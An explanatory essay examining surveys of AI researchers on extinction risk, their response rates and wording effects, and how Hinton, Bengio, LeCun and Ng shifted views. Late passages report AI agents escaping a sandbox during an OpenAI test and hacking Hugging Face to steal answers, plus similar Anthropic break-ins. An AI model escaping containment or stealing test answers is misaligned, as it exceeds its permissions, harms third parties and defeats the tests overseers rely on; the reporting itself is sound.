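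Grace also acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of each answer refers to extinction and how much to survivors permanently losing power. Some respondents wrote comments about outcomes other than extinction, and she suspects that AI researchers worry about those more often. The combined question suits a study of existential risk, which includes both, but a headline about AI wiping out humanity overstates what respondents said.

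### The 85 percent who did not answer

Critics have also said that a 15 percent response rate is too low. Grace answers that it is normal for a survey of this kind. One analysis of 199 online surveys found a median rate of 26 percent, but suggested that a rate of about 10 percent should be expected for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A University College London survey of AI researchers had a rate of 4 percent.

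To check whether the sample was representative, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66 percent as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average person invited. This supports a guess by Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who ignored her invitation. She told Scientific American that the people who answer are probably more junior, because they get less email.

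The imbalance seems to have had little effect on the risk figures. Industry and academic respondents had the same median on the extinction questions, 5 percent. AI Impacts found that 59 percent of respondents with over 1,000 citations gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 58 percent of all respondents. The share was lower, at 48 percent, among respondents who had spent at least 20 years in their field. Researchers who had studied in Asia were less likely to respond but had a higher median on the extinction questions, 10 percent, so their underrepresentation would lower the overall result.

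Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts had not invited people who publish at the main AI ethics conferences. Grace and colleagues added four venues in 2023, and the people who published there held similar opinions to the other respondents, but none of the four specialises in ethics. The results describe technical AI researchers and may not apply to people who study the social effects of AI.

Comparing careers and citations cannot show what the non-respondents, who were the majority, thought. About 58 percent of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 5 percent chance. For half of everyone contacted to agree, about 49 percent of non-respondents would have to hold the same view. If only 40 percent did, the median for everyone contacted would be below 5 percent. The survey's best-known figure, the 5 percent median, could therefore be too high even if non-respondents did not differ very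 much from respondents.

The possibility of non-response bias makes the exact median less reliable, but it does not support the claim that researchers in the field see no danger. Even if every non-respondent would have given less than 5 percent, the survey would still have found more than 1,500 published AI researchers who gave 5 percent or more.

### Did worried researchers answer more often?

People who already feared AI may have been more eager to take part. Grace thinks this is probably true of professional safety researchers, some of whom wrote to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. She argues there were too few of them to matter. Only 10.3 percent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and nearly all safety researchers would presumably have chosen that answer.

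She also doubts that many unworried people left in protest. In 2023, 95 percent of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Another 492 people opened it but answered nothing, and they could see only three pages, of which only the third mentioned extinction. If all 492 would have put the chance of the worst outcome below 5 percent, including them would bring the median below 5 percent, though probably not by much. Her argument is weaker for 2022, when only 73 percent of respondents finished, and some of those who left may have disliked the questions.

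AI Impacts also tried to find out whether its name attracted sympathisers. In 2022 Grace sent some invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation. The response rates were all 8 or 9 percent before reminders. She admits this was not a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the invitation.

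Her best evidence comes from respondents who had hardly thought about the subject. AI Impacts asked how much thought people had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The two lowest answers were "very little", with the example "I can't remember thinking about this", and "a little", for people who had discussed it a few times. Among those who chose either answer, the median on the extinction questions was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents. People with so little interest in the topic are unlikely to have joined the survey because of it, so an influx of people already worried about AI cannot explain the median.

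The check makes the figure less useful as expert opinion. It removes the people most likely to be biased by removing those who know the arguments, which leaves the first reactions of people who work in a neighbouring subject. Respondents who had thought about the issue "a lot" or "a great deal" had a higher median, 9 percent. Studying the arguments may make people more worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study them. Grace and colleagues say that their data cannot separate the two explanations.

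The check also leaves out people who refused to take part because they disapproved of the survey, as Dietterich did. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined. Twelve people used it, and two said they wanted to prevent consequences that such research might have, for example efforts to slow AI down. Twelve answers from tens of thousands of invitations are too few to show how common that motive is.

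### Money from the safety movement

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has spent heavily on AI safety, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2023 survey. Scientific American reported that AI Impacts had also received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members see AI as a leading threat to humanity. Some researchers suspect that these connections influenced the questions.

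Grace replied that funding for this work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money raised specifically for the survey was for paying respondents, and she thinks it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it. She told Scientific American that she had written one of the best accounts of the arguments against expecting extinction from AI, and that beliefs within AI Impacts were more varied than people assume.

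Others cannot check her account of her own motives, but they can check much of the work. Grace and colleagues registered the 2023 analysis in advance and have published the full set of questions and the anonymised answers, so a critic who suspects that they manipulated the numbers can recalculate them. The criticism is stronger when applied to the choice of subject. An organisation without these connections might not have asked about extinction at all, or might have spent more questions on discrimination and privacy. The choice of subject determines which of researchers' beliefs become famous, but it does not make their answers false.

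### Does 5 percent mean "almost never"?

People who are not used to probabilities may write 5 percent when they mean that something is extremely unlikely. An experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute supports this worry. Some college graduates first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way.

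Grace gives several reasons to think this did not happen in her surveys. A person who believes the chance is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. If 5 percent meant almost nothing, the many answers of 10 percent or more would also be hard to interpret. People who had thought more about the subject, and had presumably come across other small risks, gave somewhat higher figures. She adds that, as far as she knows, the enormous effect in the other study has appeared only once.

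Her second reason is the strongest. Even if every answer below 10 percent on the general version really meant zero, which would bring the median down to zero, 47 percent of the respondents would still have given a chance of at least one in ten. Her first reason is less convincing, because "5 percent" can be a polite way of saying "unlikely, but I can't rule it out", and someone using it that way has not compared 5 percent with 1 percent. AI researchers work with numbers more than most college graduates do, but the surveys have not tested them with the lightning example, so the difference between 5 percent and 1 percent deserves little weight until someone does.

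### How wording and format move the answers

The surveys contain a clearer sign that the numbers are unstable. The control version of the question covers only cases where people lose everything because they fail to control AI. The general version also covers cases where AI causes the same loss in other ways, such as a war fought with AI weapons that people still control, so its answers should be at least as high. In 2023 they were lower, with a median of 5 percent against 10 and a mean of 16.2 percent against 19.4. The means differed in the same direction in 2022, and the 2023 groups were large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

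Different people answered the two versions, so no one contradicted themselves. A likely explanation is that naming a cause makes an outcome easier to imagine, and people give higher probabilities to things they can imagine. If so, van Erven's complaint about missing mechanisms works against the sceptics, because describing a mechanism in detail might raise the numbers further.

The five-outcome format, by contrast, seems to lower the estimates. Respondents gave extremely bad outcomes an average of 9 percent in that format, but nearly the same people gave averages of 14 to 19 percent when they received an extinction question on its own. The difference is hard to justify, because "extremely bad" is at least as broad as extinction or permanent disempowerment. The five-outcome question also had respondents assume that very powerful AI would exist, which should make such outcomes more likely.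 Perhaps people who must divide 100 percent among five possibilities think harder about the good ones. Format affected forecasts of dates too. Respondents expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence in 17 years when they named a year, and in 34 when they gave probabilities. But support for safety research stayed the same when AI Impacts added work on bias to its examples of such research.

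These effects make it risky to read small changes between surveys as changes of opinion. The average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in 2023. The average on the general extinction question showed no similar fall, going from 15.7 to 16.2 percent, although only 149 people answered that question in 2022, so the earlier figure could easily be off by three points. AI Impacts also changed the order of some questions between the two years, and far more people finished the second survey. Either change could have lowered the average for extremely bad outcomes, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that ChatGPT had reassured researchers.

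## Why do other surveys of AI researchers seem to say something different?

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked thousands of AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 3 percent named existential risk. Karanam, the survey's main coder, answered the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". Yet less than a year earlier, the median respondent to AI Impacts' 2023 survey had put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5 percent. Both results can be right, because a researcher can think such a disaster has a 5 percent chance of happening and still worry most about something else.

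### How UCL ran its survey

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues collected 43,325 AI papers that researchers had posted to a large preprint repository between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random 99,516 of the papers' 165,226 authors. This group is broader than the conference authors AI Impacts surveyed, since it includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. The team offered no payment and ran the survey only in English.

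O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, but that counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 finished it, or 5.3 percent of those invited. The final dataset has 4,260 people, or about 4 percent. All three rates are well below the 15 percent that AI Impacts achieved, so non-response bias could be at least as serious in this survey.

The open question drew 3,718 written answers, which the team sorted by hand after software proved unhelpful. One researcher divided a tenth of the answers into 65 categories, and the team revised the list before coding the rest. They ended up with 51 categories and put some answers in two or three of them. The table shows the four most common worries, followed by five that concern advanced AI or a loss of control. "Alignment" here means making AI systems pursue what people actually want.

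| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% |
| Safety, without details | 1.6% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk ranks low partly because the coders split related fears into narrow categories. They put the answer "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" under existential risk, but "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" under safety. The last five rows add up to 12 percent, or slightly less if some answers fell into two of them, and this total is larger than any single category. O'Donovan and colleagues did combine four categories about how people use AI, and found that nearly 25 percent of answers mentioned at least one. But not everyone in those five rows was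 thinking of extinction, and even if 12 percent were, a large majority worried most about something else.

### How 3 percent and 5 percent fit together

Suppose Maria, the imaginary professor who saw a 5 percent chance of disaster from superintelligence, is also nearly certain that faked videos will distort the next few elections. She could honestly answer "misinformation" if UCL asked what worried her most, and "5 percent" if AI Impacts asked for the probability of extinction.

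The same thing can happen in a whole group. Imagine that 100 researchers give these probabilities of extinction:

- 40 researchers say 0 percent.
- 57 researchers say 5 percent.
- 3 researchers say 50 percent, and they are the only ones who name extinction as their greatest worry.

The median is 5 percent, and 3 percent of the group worry most about extinction. If the 57 researchers in the middle changed their answer to 0, the median would fall to 0, but the share who worried most about extinction would still be 3 percent. The UCL result therefore neither contradicts nor supports the AI Impacts median.

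Many real researchers seem to resemble Maria. In the same 2023 AI Impacts survey that produced the 5 percent median, more than half of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

A sceptic could still find it odd to give extinction a 5 percent chance but rank it below misinformation, since with about 8 billion people alive, that chance amounts to an expected 400 million deaths. Some researchers may care less about extinction because it seems far off, or because they don't think they could do anything about it. Others may not take their own 5 percent very seriously, which would fit the earlier suspicion that some people use the figure to mean "unlikely". The UCL answers can't distinguish between these explanations, but they are a reason not to assume that the typical researcher is very worried about human extinction.

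### Should anyone ask researchers for probabilities?

O'Donovan and colleagues chose not to ask for probabilities. They object that such questions treat AI researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They also think that forecasts hide the uncertainty and variety of opinion that are normal in science, and that a question about extinction doesn't accommodate other ways of thinking about risk.

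Their first objection is good, and Grace and colleagues raise much the same point. The second is less convincing. A set of probabilities shows disagreement clearly if a survey reports all the answers and not just the median. Asking for a single greatest worry hides more of it, because a researcher who gives extinction a 20 percent chance and one who thinks it impossible may both write "jobs".

They also argue that the people closest to a technology tend to be the most uncertain about it, and that their results support this. But in one of their own comparisons, the researchers were less uncertain than the public. When asked whether AI companies should need permission to train their systems on publicly available text and images, 5 percent of the researchers answered "don't know", compared with 25 percent of the public in a British poll.

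Their other results do show that most researchers are optimistic overall. About 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9 percent thought the risks were greater. This agrees with the AI Impacts results.

### How bad does a catastrophe have to be?

A survey from before ChatGPT found more concern than the UCL figure might suggest. In May and June 2022, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. It asked whether it was "plausible" that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Among those who took a side, 36 percent agreed.

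The survey's results came from 327 people who had each co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5 percent of the 6,323 researchers who qualified. The team advertised the survey on Twitter, mailing lists and elsewhere rather than drawing a random sample, and 37 percent of respondents had heard of it through Twitter. Americans made up 58 percent of respondents but only 35 percent of the members of the field's main society.

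The word "plausible" makes the 36 percent hard to compare with any probability. A reader of *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a summary by a member of the team, pointed out that the word might mean a chance of 1 percent or more to one person and "not impossible" to another. Two researchers who both put the chance at 5 percent could therefore give opposite answers. Respondents might also have imagined different events. Some comments described systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions and launch weapons, which requires no superintelligence. Other respondents said they would have agreed if the comparison had been milder than nuclear war, so the 36 percent leaves out some people who expect serious but smaller harm.

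Forecasts depend heavily on the size of the harm in question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports its panel's answers from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put that chance at 2 percent if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and at 10 percent if AI could match or surpass the best humans across mental and physical tasks by then. A journalist could truthfully report any of these three numbers as the risk experts see in AI.

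The language researchers who were concerned about catastrophe were not necessarily pessimistic about their own work. Of those who expected their field to benefit the world in future, 32 percent also thought a catastrophe plausible, compared with 60 percent of those who did not expect a benefit.

### Researchers misjudge their colleagues

Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how many of their peers agreed with each statement. They borrowed the idea from surveys of philosophers, whose organisers suspected that the accepted view in a field is often only what most people in it believe the majority thinks.

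Respondents misjudged their colleagues most on scaling, which means making existing kinds of systems bigger with more data and computing power. On average, they guessed that 47 percent of their colleagues thought scaling could solve practically any important problem in language processing, but only 17 percent did. They also guessed that 53 percent wanted more use of ideas from neighbouring sciences, when 82 percent did. They were much closer on whether AGI should be a priority, correctly expecting a fairly even split.

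Some of the error may reflect ignorance more than a shared false belief. Respondents chose among five ranges, from 0–20 percent to 80–100 percent, so random guesses would average about 50 percent. But respondents who called themselves "completely confident" were off by 20.9 percentage points on average, more than any other group.

In the press in 2015, Andrew Ng said what most of the people he talked to thought, and Bart Selman saw a change of mood among "a good fraction" of AI researchers. Both were reporting the kind of impression that Michael and colleagues tested. A well-placed researcher may know the field's most vocal opinions better than its most common ones, and can misjudge support for a view by 30 percentage points without noticing.

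### Doubts about scaling

In March 2025, AAAI (2025) published a report on the future of AI research by a panel of experienced researchers, along with a survey of its community. According to TechSpot, 76 percent of the 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

The 76 percent were giving an opinion about only one way of building advanced AI. A person can doubt that larger versions of today's systems will be enough and still expect someone to find the missing ideas. Stuart Russell, for example, contributed to the report and criticised the vast spending on scaling, yet he had been warning about advanced AI for over a decade. Treating the 76 percent as evidence of safety would repeat the mistake Oren Etzioni made with his 2016 poll.

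The figure may also describe far fewer than 475 people, because AAAI let respondents choose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55 percent chose reasoning, and 31 percent chose robots and other AI with a physical body. The published percentages on ethics and safety, down to their decimals, are consistent with a group of 160. People who choose to answer questions about AGI may also have stronger opinions on it than those who skip them.

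About two-thirds of the 475 respondents worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research. That could affect the answers to a question about scaling, because companies build the largest systems and many academics cannot afford to experiment at that size.

On the ethics questions, 75 percent of those who answered chose misinformation as one of the most pressing challenges, which fits the UCL results. In their chapter, Russell and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer suggest that researchers prefer to discuss present harms because earlier rounds of hype and disappointment taught the field to avoid speculating about the future.

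### Are people who know the arguments more worried?

Field looked for the reasons behind researchers' opinions. The survey went by email to about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Of the 111 who responded, about 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate such risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. These views are consistent, because someone can think the public exaggerates a danger and still want specialists to study it.

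Far fewer respondents knew the ideas behind the warnings. Field states in the summary that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the tendency of AI systems with different goals to share sub-goals. But the detailed results show that 21 percent knew it well or fairly well, and about another 16 percent knew a little about it.

Respondents who knew more about safety research tended to worry more. Only 15 percent of those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of the others. Respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for only about 5 percent of the variation in opinion.

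Field suggests that much scepticism may come from not knowing the research. But as with the similar pattern in the AI Impacts surveys, people may have learned about the research because they were already worried. Field's sample also included about ten safety researchers, who knew the terms and were far more concerned than everyone else. They could account for a good part of the weak correlation between knowing the terms and being concerned.

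The survey included a small experiment that might have settled the matter. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, read one of four short passages, assigned at random, and rated the statements again. The passages came from Russell, Bill Joy's 2000 essay, a dramatic scenario by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little for Field to conclude that the readings had an effect. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It also couldn't show whether months of study would change opinions, because respondents read for only a few minutes.

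About half of the respondents agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, although most did not know the term "instrumental convergence". The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with some standard machine learning concepts. Each side could therefore find some support in the same data for accusing the other of ignorance.

### Asking people who work on the problem

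Surveys tend to find more concern the more they select for people who already study advanced AI. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, conducted in August and September 2025, about AI systems that could do AI research. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason was that it would speed up every other danger, and nearly as many feared that AI would advance faster than people and institutions could adapt.

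Field and colleagues invited 182 people, including these 25. They found seven of them by searching for papers on subjects such as intelligence explosions, eight through conference workshops on related topics, and ten through recommendations and contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers. The team looked for people who disagreed with one another, but nearly all had some connection to the subject. The figure of 20 out of 25 is useful for understanding how such people reason, but it can't show how common the worry is across the field.

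Many of the interviewees were less certain than that total suggests. Sixteen raised technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, such as limits on computing power, so at least 11 of them must also have considered automated AI research a leading risk. These views are compatible, since people can worry about explosive growth without thinking it likely.

Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their own work, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they discussed the possibility regularly and had watched earlier objections fail. One academic feared that raising it at a university would make them seem "a bit of a crackpot". Some interviewees pointed out that people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and that the companies have investors to impress. Company researchers may also have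 learned things from unreleased systems that academics don't know, but the interviews don't show how much of the disagreement comes from that knowledge and how much from these other influences.

An even more selective group gave much higher figures. In February 2026, the organisers of an invitation-only summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent. The lowest answer was 5 percent, the same as the median in the AI Impacts surveys. The summit's question covered all causes, not only AI, so the two groups may differ somewhat less about AI than the figures suggest.

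Selection alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose 200 of 2,000 AI researchers put the risk at 25 percent or more, and a tenth of them (20 people) go into AI safety, along with one in 200 of the other 1,800 (nine people). Then 20 of the 29 safety researchers would put the risk at 25 percent or more, although only a tenth of the whole field does and nobody has changed their mind.

The summit then narrowed the group further by inviting leaders, who are probably more committed than the average safety researcher. One critic thought the guests represented perhaps 30 percent of the thinking on the subject. This doesn't show that the guests' estimates are wrong, and they have studied the question far longer than most AI researchers. But a headline saying that "AI experts" see a 25 percent risk would be about as misleading as one citing the UCL survey to claim that AI researchers see none.

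### Slowing down or stopping

Opinions about how fast AI should advance are separate from estimates of its danger. Field asked when people should build AGI and offered four answers: never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible. Respondents disagreed widely, even within the same profession. Someone who chose "soon, but not as fast as possible" may or may not have wanted a slowdown, depending on how fast they thought AI was already advancing.

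A survey reported in November 2026 raises the same difficulty. Over half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, but the result deserves little weight without the survey's exact wording and a description of its sample. That majority could consist almost entirely of people who want somewhat more testing before each release, or it could include many who want a ban.

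## Who changed their mind after 2022, and who did not?

Surveys of AI researchers rarely show who has changed their mind, because each survey reaches different people. Better evidence comes from well-known researchers who discussed the danger both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun are the most useful to compare. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for their work on deep learning, and all signed the 2015 open letter. By 2026 Hinton and Bengio were deeply concerned that AI could bring disaster, while LeCun was not worried "at all" about it wiping out humanity.

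### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton changed his mind more about when advanced AI would arrive than about whether it was dangerous. In a 2015 profile of Bostrom for The New Yorker, Raffi Khatchadourian reported that Hinton expected advanced AI no sooner than 2070. Asked whether people could control it, Hinton replied that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. He kept working on AI because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". The next year he was among the AAAI fellows who answered Etzioni's poll. If he still had 2070 in mind, he would have chosen "more than 25 years", and Etzioni would have counted him among the experts who saw no threat.

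Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 and told The New York Times that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. His technical reason, given in interviews that year, was that copies of a digital neural network can each train on different data and then pool what they have learned by exchanging the numbers that make up the network. Thousands of copies can therefore acquire what any one of them learns, while people pass on knowledge slowly, through language. Hinton had long assumed that artificial networks would improve by becoming more like the brain. But GPT-4 had far fewer connections than a brain and held far more knowledge than any person, which made him suspect that such systems already learned in a better way than the brain does.

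Hinton has repeatedly shortened his estimate of when AI might become dangerous. He told the BBC in September 2026 that he had first expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now thought it might come within ten, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). His probability estimate has changed much less. He first gave a figure of about 10 percent in 2023 and raised it a year later, and in October 2026 he told The Guardian that the chance of extinction in the next few decades was 10 to 20 percent, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026).

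Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, had complained the month before that this number was not based on science or research, and that coming from a scientist did not make it scientific. The objection is fair, though Huang sells the chips that AI companies depend on. Hinton largely accepts it, since he told the BBC that nobody knows how to make a good estimate. He replied to Huang that he was not making a prediction, only conveying that something extremely serious could really happen. But he also told the BBC that it would be silly to put the chance at only 1 percent, and it is hard to see how he can rule out that figure if nobody knows how to estimate the chance.

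In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) quotes Hinton as warning that AI could turn against people without a malicious human behind it, because it "may derive subgoals" that make it want them gone. Yudkowsky and colleagues had argued much the same in 2010. Hinton's change of mind therefore adds little to the argument that such AI would be dangerous, but it does mean that someone who understands neural networks unusually well thinks such AI may be close.

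Hinton does not want to stop AI development. In an October 2026 interview described by the Chinese site 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he said AI was too valuable to refuse and that its developers should have to prove a system safe before release, as drug companies do. He thought governments might have only a year or two to prepare. That month he also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, according to Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026).

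In 2015 Bengio told Popular Science that AI systems were primitive and that even a machine with the intelligence of a mouse was a long way off. He later heard the case for worry from students and read Russell's 2019 book on controlling AI, but neither changed his priorities. In an August 2023 essay on his website, he attributed this partly to researchers' desire to feel good about their work. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then led him to revise his estimate for human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence.

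In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build AI without goals of its own. He told Fortune in January 2026 that its research had made him much more optimistic about finding a technical solution. That October, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) still described him and Hinton as deeply concerned, which is compatible with his optimism if he fears that nobody will find a solution in time.

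Both men became alarmed when they concluded that advanced AI was much closer than they had thought. Popular Science had noted in 2015 that researchers' reassurances commonly relied on advanced AI being far off, so unsurprisingly, some of them stopped being reassured when their estimates shortened. But both men had misjudged the speed of progress in a field they helped create, which is a reason not to rely heavily on their new estimates.

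### LeCun and Ng

LeCun has become less interested in early precautions. In 2015 he wanted people to design precautions even against a very unlikely and distant AI uprising. In May 2023 he wrote on Twitter that discussing how to make superhuman AI safe was premature until someone had a basic design for AI as smart as a dog. He thinks language models don't understand the physical world and can't plan well enough to reach human-level intelligence. He also argues that intelligence doesn't create a desire to dominate, and that engineers will build safe goals into more capable designs.

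The comparison with dogs is a poor guide to what AI could do by late 2026, when an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with an unreleased model. LeCun can still answer that mathematics requires no understanding of the physical world. But a system could do great harm through computer networks without that understanding, so his doubts about language models don't remove every reason for concern.

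An incident in July 2026 tested LeCun's position. During an OpenAI cybersecurity test, AI agents broke out of their sandbox, or isolated test environment, and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers. LeCun told Forlini that such incidents were "totally preventable". He said the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed" and the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

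Poor security was clearly part of the cause. But OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' hacking skills, not to have them break into another company, so LeCun's description fits Russell's warning about systems that do what people ask rather than what they want. Anthropic also changed its explanation of similar break-ins by its own models. According to Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, it first called them mostly operational failures. In September, after finding another case, it put more weight on the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness.

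LeCun also distrusts the people giving the warnings. He told Forlini that many people in AI safety have an agenda, by which he meant effective altruism, and that its followers in AI companies suffer from "paranoia". Forlini notes that, according to the Financial Times, some staff at leading AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. This suggests that their fear is sincere, but it doesn't show whether the fear is justified. LeCun has an interest of his own, since he now runs AMI Labs, a company betting on a different approach to AI.

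Andrew Ng's position has changed the least. In 2015 he compared preventing evil AI to fighting overpopulation on Mars. In December 2023 he told a US Senate forum that AI had roughly a one in 10 million chance of causing human extinction over a century (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). Hinton's lower figure, 10 percent, is a million times higher and covers only a few decades, so no survey average can usefully represent both men.

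In his newsletter in 2023, Ng argued that people have long managed things more powerful than any individual, such as companies and governments. This is a serious argument, but companies and governments consist of people, who need to survive like everyone else. In September 2026 he told Bloomberg TV that the warnings were "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry was stoking fear for publicity and to shape regulation. He had told the Senate forum that large companies wanted rules that would "pull up the ladder" against new competitors. These motives would explain why companies might exaggerate a danger, but they can't support odds as low as one in 10 million, because companies can also profit from talking about a real danger.

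Ng and Hinton disagreed about AI risk, but after a conversation in June 2023 they announced that AI scientists should try to reach a consensus on it, as climate scientists had on global warming. More than three years later, the two of them had still not reached a consensus with each other.

### The 2023 statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other risks to society such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it by the time it appeared. Hinton and Bengio headed the list, followed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories included Russell, Bill Gates and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist.

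The organisers wrote that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts shared that concern. Their director, Dan Hendrycks, told The New York Times that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only a handful of "doomers". Russell had reported in 2015 that senior researchers were privately worried, but nobody could check this, whereas the names of those who signed in May 2023 were public.

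The list also let people who feared AI use the credential argument that had been used against them. In 2015 critics could dismiss the best-known of them, Hawking, Musk and Gates, because they had not worked on AI. Those who feared AI could now cite two of the three winners of the Turing Award for deep learning and the heads of three leading AI companies. Gates, whose remark had made headlines by itself in 2015, was one name among many on the list. Supporters could ask why anyone should trust a columnist over Hinton, much as Naam had asked what actual AI researchers thought. The new version of the argument is better because its experts work in roughly the right subject, but it still leaves out the reasons for believing them.

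Unlike the 2015 letter, this one mentioned extinction, so its signers could not honestly say they had been thinking only of self-driving cars. But the sentence gives no probability, date or policy. Researchers who put the risk at 1 percent and at 50 percent could both sign it, even if they disagreed about what to do. By November 2026, Hendrycks wanted companies to pause the training of frontier AI, the most capable systems. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to Constantin's *DealBook AGI panel* (2026).

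Critics replied that the signatures were not a sample, since the organisers collected names from people who agreed and did not count those who refused. Even if all 350 signatories had been AI researchers, they would have equalled less than 2 percent of the 18,459 authors whom AI Impacts contacted that autumn. The statement therefore shows that a few hundred people, some of them unusually eminent, were concerned. AI Impacts' survey is much better evidence of how common the concern was.

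Critics also argued that the heads of AI companies gain when their products sound powerful, and may want regulation that burdens smaller rivals. At a Senate hearing two weeks earlier, Altman had proposed licences for the most powerful AI systems, which gave the suspicion some support. This self-interest is a reason to discount the executives' signatures, but the argument applies less to Hinton, who had just given up a job at Google, or to Bengio, a university professor.

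The third reply was that equally eminent researchers had not signed. LeCun answered that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, mainly because it did not exist yet. Ng wrote that AI would help people survive pandemics, climate change and asteroids, so anyone who wanted humanity to thrive should speed up its development. Together, the statement and these replies refute anyone who still says that no real AI researcher fears extinction, and anyone who says that all of them do.

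### Pacing the Frontier

A much larger group signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier AI companies that appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. One copy has 1,171 signatories, and a later one has 1,386. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Google's vice president for AI safety. Because companies believed they were close to automating AI research, the signatories warned of "a real risk" that AI would start to improve faster than people could understand or control it.

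The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not mention extinction. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of the signatories, as saying that "they don't want a pause". They want the option of one, which does not mean they expect to need it.

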